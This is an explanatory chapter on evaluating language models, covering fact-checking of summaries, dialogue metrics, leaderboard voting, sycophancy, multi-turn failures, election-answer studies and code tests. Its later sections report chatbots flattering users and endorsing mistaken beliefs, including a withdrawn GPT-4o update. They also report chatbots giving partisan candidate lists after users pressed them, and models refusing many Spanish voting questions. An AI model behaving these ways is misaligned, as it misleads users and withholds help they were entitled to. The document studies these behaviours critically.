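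To locate errors, an evaluator can split a summary into claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this into a widely used method. It breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford" becomes four: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and she taught at Oxford. The evaluator then looks for each fact in a trusted source and calculates the share that the source supports:

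$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of supported facts in } y}{\text{number of facts in } y}$$

The last of the four facts is false, so the score is 75%.

Splitting sentences into individual facts matters because many sentences are only partly right. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If an evaluator rejects any text with an error, a biography that is two-thirds right and one that is one-tenth right both score zero.

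The team asked three systems of the time for the biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%. Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored only 71%, although it could in principle have copied the right Wikipedia page. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the researchers built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts and another checks each fact against retrieved passages. Its estimates of a system's overall score came within two percentage points of the human result.

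Evaluators test a summary for faithfulness by checking it against its source document instead of Wikipedia. The method depends on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates: whether the source supports a fact is beyond reasonable dispute, every fact is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia mostly satisfy these assumptions, but summaries often don't. The method counts a wrong dose in a medical summary and a wrong middle initial as one error each, and a document that reports two sides of a quarrel may support two conflicting claims.

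*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes three later methods that changed individual steps. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and then runs up to five rounds of web searches. VeriScore first discards opinions, metaphors and other statements that nobody could verify. FaStFact accepts the model's label when the model is almost certain and searches only for the remaining claims. All three use a language model to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, and that model also makes mistakes.

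### The average or the weakest sentence

Once every claim has a label, the evaluator has to combine the labels into a score. If a summary has three sentences, two faithful (1) and one not (0), the mean is 0.67 and the minimum is 0. The mean measures how much of the summary is faithful, which an editor comparing two systems may want to know. A doctor who will paste the summary into a patient's record needs the minimum, because it shows whether the whole summary can be used without correction.

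Even rare errors can spoil many summaries, as the earlier example of 20 claims showed, and they can also be serious. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from generated clinical summaries. The clinicians classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that these could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

Researchers usually consider a summary unfaithful if even one of its sentences is unsupported. Most test collections, however, record only one human label per summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators did not apply this strict rule when choosing the label. Checking every sentence is tiring, and a mostly correct summary makes a good impression.

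To find out, they had five open-weight language models label every sentence in four collections of human-labelled summaries and other generated texts. For each text they computed the minimum and the mean of the sentence labels, then measured how strongly each correlated with the human label. If annotators had followed the strict rule and the model judges were accurate enough, the minimum should have correlated more strongly.

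The judges' accuracy matters because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little, so inaccurate judges could make strict annotators look lenient. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of sentences a judge could mislabel before this happened. The limit was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries, and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the remaining two collections, any error rate below 50% was acceptable. They then labelled 492 sentences themselves and found that every judge was within the limits. The calculation assumes that a judge's errors are independent across sentences, which may not be quite true.

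The researchers also looked for individual mistakes. They called a summary suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but all five judges flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. They reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries from each collection, checking the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Collection | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
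|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On HaluEval, by far the largest collection, the best judge's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. The evidence from AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm is weaker, though it doesn't show that their labels are sound. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

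The 40% figure for AggreFact-Other calls for some caution because many of the texts are claims or answers to questions rather than summaries, and the sentence-splitting program often cut them into fragments. The reviewers could not judge 54% of the "sentences" in a random sample. The last column also counts sentences with confirmed errors, not summaries, and the reviewers were the paper's authors. Still, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences contained real errors in summaries that people had marked as faithful.

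When the team split single sentences into claims, people's labels for the sentences again fitted the mean claim score better than the minimum. This held for all five judges on two further collections.

This complicates the usual test of an automatic faithfulness score, which is how well it agrees with human labels. A score can agree well with those labels because neither reflects the occasional error. It is safer for an evaluator who needs the strict rule to collect a human label for every sentence and take the minimum.

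### Is summarisation solved?

By 2023 some researchers thought language models had made most work on summarisation unnecessary. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) argued this most strongly, in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with older fine-tuned systems and with human-written summaries on five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue and code, and writing summaries in a different language from the source. Each task had 50 texts, all more recent than the models' training data. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs, and they preferred the language models' summaries on every task.

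The models also seemed more accurate. Annotators found 62 hallucinated sentences in people's summaries of groups of news articles and 5 in GPT-4's. For code summaries, the numbers were 46 and 9. People did slightly better only on the cross-lingual task (15 against 16).

Other comparisons had similar results. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), evaluators chose the best of three summaries of a scientific paper, two of which were written by language models. The models' summaries received 83% of the votes, but random voting would have given them 67%, and the test had only 30 samples. The paper declined to conclude that the models were superior.

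These results deserve to be taken seriously, particularly as a comparison with earlier systems. Their value as a comparison with people depends on how good the human summaries were. The references in common news collections can be poor, so a model can beat them without matching a careful writer. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its official reference summary, and Pu and colleagues themselves noticed human references that were incomplete or not fluent.

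Liu and colleagues revisited the question in June 2026 with five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their five datasets were more demanding than short news articles and contained Chinese novels, scientific papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles, recorded research talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 source texts, three crowd workers saw the human summary and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed the qualifying test.

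The crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. When the models were the judges, excluding each model's ratings of its own summaries, they ranked the human summaries higher even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

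The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to write 120 new ones without AI tools. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew. Better prompting helped the models a little. On a smaller sample, people won 68% of the faithfulness comparisons under the standard prompt, and 64% when each model first criticised and revised its own draft.

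Liu and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagreed because earlier annotators, asked only which summary they preferred, were swayed by smooth writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own figures of 66% to 90% also come from overall rankings, although their annotators had scored the separate qualities as well. The studies also used different documents. On the scientific papers, model judges rated the human summaries more informative by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 points for the longest third. Neither study separates the effects of the documents, the quality of the human writers and the questions annotators were asked.

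A crowd worker who gives a long summary a single mark for faithfulness may form a general impression instead of checking each sentence, as Zhang and colleagues found. This doesn't obviously favour either side, but we can't tell from the faithfulness ratings how many summaries were free of errors.

The researchers ran the models between March and mid-May 2026. Developers have since released newer models, which may have closed some of the gap.

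### The document or the world

The studies also disagree because they counted different things as errors. Pu and colleagues compared summaries only with their sources, so a true fact that a human writer added from memory counted as a hallucination. They reported that 73% of human hallucinations in summaries of groups of news articles, and 89% in code summaries, were extrinsic, meaning that they added information not found in the source.

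If we generously assume that every extrinsic addition was true, about 5 errors by people and 6 by GPT-4 would remain for code, and the model's apparent advantage would disappear. For news groups, about 17 errors by people and 3 by GPT-4 would remain, so counting extrinsic additions as errors does not explain the model's advantage there.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect directly. They scored all the summaries with FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, first allowing evidence from both the source document and the web. On a scale from 0 to 1, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. Without web search, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on four datasets, but they scored lower on the scientific papers, at 0.69 compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the models' summaries.

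The human summaries in that dataset are news articles about research. A journalist writing about a gene-editing paper will often explain what a gene is, which the paper may not do. That explanation counts as unsupported when the paper is the only evidence. The models kept closer to the text, so they lost fewer points for unsupported claims.

Checking against the web has problems as well. The search could find the published news article that the human summary was taken from, and a claim would then be used as evidence for itself. All four methods also used GPT-5.4 to split and check the claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent methods would be.

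Neither rule is right for every purpose. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract says, and a true statement about the law that isn't in the contract could mislead. Someone reading about a new drug in a newspaper may need the background. The instructions to the writer should settle which rule applies. In the June 2026 study, the prompt for scientific papers invited explanations of technical terms, while the other four prompts forbade outside information.

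### What a summary leaves out

None of these checks can detect a missing fact, because they examine only the claims in the summary. A summary with just one true sentence scores 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score measures precision but not recall, and that a model can improve it by writing less or declining to answer.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example from Reddit. A user had forgotten to give one employer her schedule from another job, was left off the week's rota, and asked how to make amends. A labeller rated the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", as a summary of the post and gave it 7 out of 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

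In a medical summary, leaving out a finding can be more dangerous than making one up. Suppose a trial finds that a drug relieves pain but also increases heart attacks. A summary that reports only the pain relief contains no false claim, but it would badly mislead readers about the drug.

Williams designed an evaluation of clinical trial summaries to find such gaps. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and health insurers. One annotator marked 51 pairs of trial and summary on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The criteria included whether the main outcomes were present, whether side effects got proper attention, and whether the summary selectively reported favourable results. Selective reporting averaged 2.71, much better than the 1.55 for unsupported claims, but with one annotator and a small sample, these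 figures are a first indication at best. Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically with an entailment model, but that score is based only on the sentences in the summary, so it would not fall if a side effect were missing.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the summary should include. An evaluator can write the list before seeing any summaries and then calculate the share of its items that each summary covers. If a trial summary makes six claims, all supported, but mentions only three of the five facts on the list, its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%.

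A reference summary can serve as a rough list of what a summary should cover, and ROUGE's recall was useful for checking that coverage as long as the system used the same words. But the right list depends on the reader. In the evaluation by Williams, insurers needed the trial's primary endpoint and its statistical significance, while patients needed a plain account of the risks and benefits, so a summary could cover everything one group needed and miss half of what the other did.

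## Judging dialogue

An evaluator can check a summary against the original document, but most conversation has no such source. If someone writes "I love tennis", a good reply might name a player, ask how often they play or mention a match on television. A reference reply written by one person is only one of these possibilities. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that found that BLEU, a word-matching score similar to ROUGE, correlates poorly with people's judgements of chatbots.

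Researchers therefore asked people to judge each reply in its context, which left them to decide what exactly to ask.

### Sensible but empty

Adiwardana and colleagues built a chatbot called Meena at Google and had crowd workers answer up to two questions about each reply. The workers first judged whether the reply made sense, given the conversation so far. It failed if it was confusing, out of context or factually wrong. If it passed, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific because it suits only a few messages, unlike "That's nice", which would suit dozens.

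To show why one question was not enough, the researchers wrote a trivial program, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. But they judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The average of the two percentages was 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT. In free conversations, the same average was 79% for Meena and 86% for people.

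Individual verdicts were noisy. Crowd workers agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, and some of that agreement was due to chance, since there were only two possible answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. The researchers therefore collected five verdicts per reply and averaged over many replies.

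### The scores used for LaMDA

Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, is no longer a current product, but it is still a good example because its developers defined their scores and voting rules unusually clearly. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept Meena's two questions and added five more measures.

| Score | What it measures | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Share of replies that make sense and contradict nothing said earlier | 3 of 5 |
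| Specificity | Share that are sensible and also fit this conversation in particular | 3 of 5 |
| Interestingness | Share that are specific and also likely to hold attention, or are witty, unexpected or insightful | 3 of 5 |
| Safety | Share that break none of a list of rules, for example against harmful suggestions and unfair bias | 2 of 3 for every rule |
| Groundedness | Of the replies that make claims about the world, the share whose claims a known source supports | 2 of 3 |
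| Informativeness | Of all replies, the share that make such claims with a known source to support them | 2 of 3 |
| Citation accuracy | Of the replies whose claims are not common knowledge, the share that link to their sources | 2 of 3 |

The developers added interestingness because a reply can be sensible and specific but useless. In their example, someone asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it. If a crowd worker did not find a reply sensible, the developers also counted it as neither specific nor interesting, even if it was witty.

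Majority voting reduces noise, but it also removes minority opinions. Suppose 30% of people would find a certain reply offensive. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters see nothing wrong with it is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

so the reply would usually count as safe. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined patterns of disagreement among their raters, and that behaviour some groups find reasonable may offend others.

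### Turning a reply back into a label

The developers also used the raters' verdicts to fine-tune LaMDA. Each training example contained a message, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and a rating of 1 or 0. The developers could then add "sensible" after any new reply and read off the probability that LaMDA assigned to "1" as the next token.

This step assigns a class label to open-ended text. The reply can be any string, but the label has only two possible values, so a developer can use the older tools to measure how often the predicted label matches the raters' verdict, check its calibration and set a threshold. But the label is only a prediction of what raters would say, so if they tend to miss a certain kind of error, LaMDA will learn to miss it too.

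To answer a message, LaMDA samples several candidate replies. (Before fine-tuning, the model sampled 16.) It discards those with a predicted safety below a threshold and ranks the rest by

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose three candidates survive the safety filter after a user writes "I love tennis":

| Candidate | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
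|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| "Do you play, or mostly watch?" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.80 |
| "My racket is afraid of the sea." | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.60 |

LaMDA would send the second response. With equal weights, the third would have won by 2.40 to 2.00. The developers said only that giving sensibleness triple weight had worked well for all the scores.

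None of this checks whether a claim is true, so the developers also trained LaMDA to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowd workers looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote the unsupported ones, and the developers trained LaMDA to imitate them. When a user asked about Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures, LaMDA's draft made the plausible-sounding claim that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. But Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, some fifty years after Miró's career began in 1918.

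LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice and got two passages from a gallery's website, neither of which mentioned any influence on Miró. It dropped the claim from its final reply and wrote instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, with a link. The lack of support in the search results did not show that the original claim was false, and a true claim that the search missed could have been dropped in the same way.

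### What scale did not improve

Raters found 92.3% of the finished system's replies sensible. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, and 65% of the replies that needed a citation had one.

Thoppilan and colleagues also compared models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the larger models wrote better replies. Their replies were also better grounded, perhaps because the models had memorised more uncommon facts, but still far less so than those of people who could use search tools. Safety barely improved with size, as one would expect, since a model trained to predict text from the web has to predict the harmful parts as well. Fine-tuning on the raters' verdicts improved every score. The researchers thought that without fine-tuning, a model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to write equally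 sensible replies.

### Claiming less

Groundedness and informativeness have the same numerator but different denominators. Of 200 replies, suppose 100 make claims about the world and a known source supports 73 of those. Then

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{73}{100} = 73\% \qquad \text{informativeness} = \frac{73}{200} = 36.5\%$$

Now suppose the developers make the chatbot more cautious. It makes claims in only 40 of the 200 replies, and 36 of these are supported. Groundedness rises to 90%, but informativeness falls to 18%, and users get about half as many supported replies as before. Many of the other 160 replies may be remarks like "That's a great idea", which don't affect groundedness.

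Informativeness alone would be no better as a target. A chatbot that made claims in 180 replies, with the claims supported in 90 of them, would raise informativeness to 45% but give users 90 replies with unsupported claims instead of 27. The two scores need to be read together, like the precision and recall of a summary.

### What the LaMDA tests left out

The quality test reused 1,477 conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had compiled for Meena. Each had one to three turns, and the chatbot supplied the next reply. This test cannot detect a chatbot that contradicts itself after 20 turns. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed other faults of this kind, such as LaMDA repeatedly promising to answer a question later or making up details about the user. Adiwardana and colleagues also let people chat freely with Meena for 14 to 28 turns, but they too scored one reply at a time. Every reply in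 a conversation can be sensible and specific without the user getting any closer to what they wanted.

The human baseline was also weak. The crowd workers who provided it had little training and no incentive to write good replies, and LaMDA beat them on interestingness. LaMDA was also more informative than the workers when they had no search tools, but far less informative when they could search. Whether it had reached "human level" therefore depended on which people it was compared with and what they could look up.

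Groundedness also has the same limit as faithfulness in summaries: a reply can be perfectly grounded and still false if its source is wrong.

### Letting users vote

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, takes a different approach and leaves the criteria to its users. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that simply averaging each model's wins would ignore the strength of its opponents. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives every chatbot a rating $R$ and assumes that

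$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Apart from the scale, this is the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward model for summaries. The ratings are the ones that best fit all the votes. Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. A gap of 200 points raises this to 76%, while a gap of 10 points gives only 51%, an advantage that no individual user would notice.

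Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against opponents rated 1,000, and model B wins 50% against opponents rated 1,200. A's rating is about 1,100 and B's is 1,200, so B ranks higher despite winning less often.

A rating of this kind only compares models with one another. A 64% win rate could mean that one model is right 95% of the time and the other 90%, or that both are usually wrong and one writes better. A single number also cannot show that voters prefer one model for poetry and another for tax questions.

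By 2025 the Arena had become the most influential ranking of chatbots, so AI companies had strong reasons to want a high place. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set drawn from the Arena.

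They also counted 205 models that the Arena had quietly stopped showing to users, although it officially listed only 47 as withdrawn. This can make ratings less reliable because users' questions change over time, and a withdrawn model gets no votes on newer questions. The researchers disclosed that some of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several figures. It put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about what "open" means. Singh and colleagues estimated that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights are free to download, a total of 38.6%.

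The more important dispute concerned private testing. Singh and colleagues had simulated testing 20 versions and keeping the best, which raised the score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, reported another simulation in which 50 identical versions ended up with nearly the same score. The gain from keeping the best version depends on how much the versions differ. If they are identical, their scores vary only through luck in the voting, and with a standard deviation of 5 points the best of 20 would be about 9 points above average. If the versions really behave differently and the standard deviation is 50 points, the best would be about 93 points above average. Much of that advantage would be real popularity with Arena voters, which might not carry over to other people.

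LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought this did not address the problem, because a company that can hide its other scores has an incentive to keep trying until one version does well. When Llama 4 launched, the version on the leaderboard had already turned out to be different from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version and tightened its rules. The Decoder reported that LMArena was also reviewing some of the proposals by Singh and colleagues, including fairer ways of choosing which models users see.

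### Votes for pleasing answers

Even a perfectly run vote measures what users like, and they may like a reply for the wrong reasons. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models could become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company said voters often chose an impressive-looking answer over a correct one. One example was the special Llama 4 version's reply to "what time is it?", which used bullet points, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question. Surge AI's disagreement does not prove the votes wrong, and 500 is a small sample.

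Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to spot than emojis. A sycophantic model might, for example, agree with a user's mistaken belief. On the Arena, the person who asks the question also judges the replies, so someone who holds a mistaken belief is unlikely to penalise a reply that repeats it.

A modest preference for agreement is enough to change a ranking. Suppose two models are equally good on 80% of prompts. On the other 20%, the user has made a mistake, which model A corrects and model B endorses. If users prefer the endorsement 70% of the time, B wins

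$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 54\%$$

of the votes and gets a rating about 28 points higher, although it is the less reliable model.

The same thing can happen when companies train on user ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it later acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. Its tests before the release, including a trial with users, had looked good.

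An evaluator can test for sycophancy without relying on anyone's preferences by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user claiming to believe a wrong answer. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in the neutral version and 70 when the user states a wrong belief, the 20-point drop measures how much that belief sways its answers. User ratings cannot provide this measure because they contain no independent record of the right answer.

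### Losing the thread

The tests above judge one reply at a time, but people often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested models on the same tasks with the instructions given either all at once or over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, including programming problems, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the facts one message at a time.

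The answer is five hours, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour. But if the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will give three hours and may keep using the same approach afterwards.

A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers ran every task ten times with each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores fell by 39% on average compared with giving the whole instruction at once. The paper's introduction describes the change as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Scores fell even though a model could try an answer at any turn, and on tasks like these the conversation ended successfully as soon as one answer was right.

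Splitting the instructions had not made them much harder to understand, since the models kept 95% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. The models had also kept most of their ability. Their best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

Laban and Hayashi found several likely causes. The models proposed complete solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. They also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation than to its beginning and end. Models trained to reason before answering did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. For GPT-4o, repeating all the facts in a final message raised the average score on four tasks from 59% to 77%,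 still well below the 93% it reached when the whole instruction came first.

The simulated user differed from real users in ways that could bias the result in either direction. It revealed exactly one fact per message, which few people do, though two models had the same trouble when the instruction came in only two parts. It also stuck to the task, whereas real users change their minds, wander off the subject and forget to mention things. Laban and Hayashi therefore thought the drop was probably larger in practice.

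The 15 models are now old, but later work suggests that newer models have the same problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) wrote that even frontier models still did worse when information arrived over several turns. They trained smaller models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a split instruction as they would to the complete one. One copy of each model saw the whole task at once, and a second copy learned to match the first while seeing the task in pieces. After training, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

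Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models are capable enough and that the trouble comes from a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. The success of self-teaching partly supports them, since no stronger model had to supply the missing skill. For someone judging a chatbot, however, the cause matters less than the result, because a user who receives the wrong program after six messages is not helped by the model's ability to write the right one from a single message.

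### Election answers in 2026

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report interim results from a large test of chatbots on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The research firm Dewey Digital took common questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers from seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

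In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of faulty answers ranged widely, from about a third for Claude to a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. If each system answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

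McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the findings for the broadcaster NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle. The same model can behave differently under different default instructions, so an evaluator should test the version that people use.

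For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses gave no answer, including refusals and error messages, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A score that counted only false statements would miss these failures, just as LaMDA's groundedness metric left out replies that made no claims.

Other tests that year produced very different figures, partly because they counted different things, so a chatbot's error rate means little without the questions and the scoring rule. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers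 incomplete or outdated. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides for addresses in every US county, and the chatbots did not give the address's congressional district 48% of the time.

Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors to inaccurate websites that seemed to have been written with AI. A clearer case of answers that had sources but were false came to light in October, when a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating its surveys. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, searched the answers it had already collected and found 869 that quoted the invented figures, covering 15 of the 63 races. None cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited well-known sites that collect polls and had included Wedgewood's numbers in good faith. A rater following LaMDA's rules could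 have found a respectable source for such a claim and marked it as grounded.

NPR also ran its own small test, in which the number of turns changed the result. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots for voting advice in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, so a test with one message per conversation would have given them a perfect score. The reporters then said they were in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT each gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates that matched their stated views. None gave the independent a list, and Gemini refused throughout.

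OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had presented its lists as answers to the criteria in the prompts. It also said that requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure measures how often people ask for such advice, whereas NPR tested how chatbots respond when they do. A developer needs both the frequency of these requests and the rate of faulty responses to estimate how many users a fault will affect.

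## Judging generated code

Generated code seems easy to judge, because a computer can run it and check the result. A function meant to add two numbers should return 5 when given 2 and 3, however it is written. A program that behaves as specified is called functionally correct. Researchers usually check this with unit tests, short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. Each program then gets a pass or fail, much like a class label.

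Tests can miss cases nobody thought to include, and they can require behaviour that the specification doesn't mention. Both problems have distorted the scores of coding systems.

### HumanEval and Codex

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented OpenAI's Codex, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. To test Codex, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems, and Codex might have seen those solutions in training.

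Each problem gives the name of a function and a description in English. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Since Python counts positions from zero, the answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 5 + 7, or 12. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

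Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, the word-matching score that also worked poorly for chatbots. Suppose the task is to keep only the positive numbers in a list, and the reference solution uses the condition `x > 0`. A program with `x >= 0` differs by one symbol but wrongly keeps zeros, while a correct program that copies the positive numbers one by one in a loop may look quite different from the reference.

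Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs on four randomly chosen problems. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones, so no BLEU threshold would have separated the two groups.

### Calculating pass@k

Chen and colleagues measured success over several attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes. To estimate it, they generated a larger number of programs, $n$, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated how often a random selection of $k$ programs would include at least one of those $c$. This estimate depends less on luck than generating only $k$ programs and checking whether any of them passes.

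There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ programs from $n$. A selection contains no passing program only if all $k$ come from the $n - c$ failures, which can happen in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways. Subtracting that share from 1 gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

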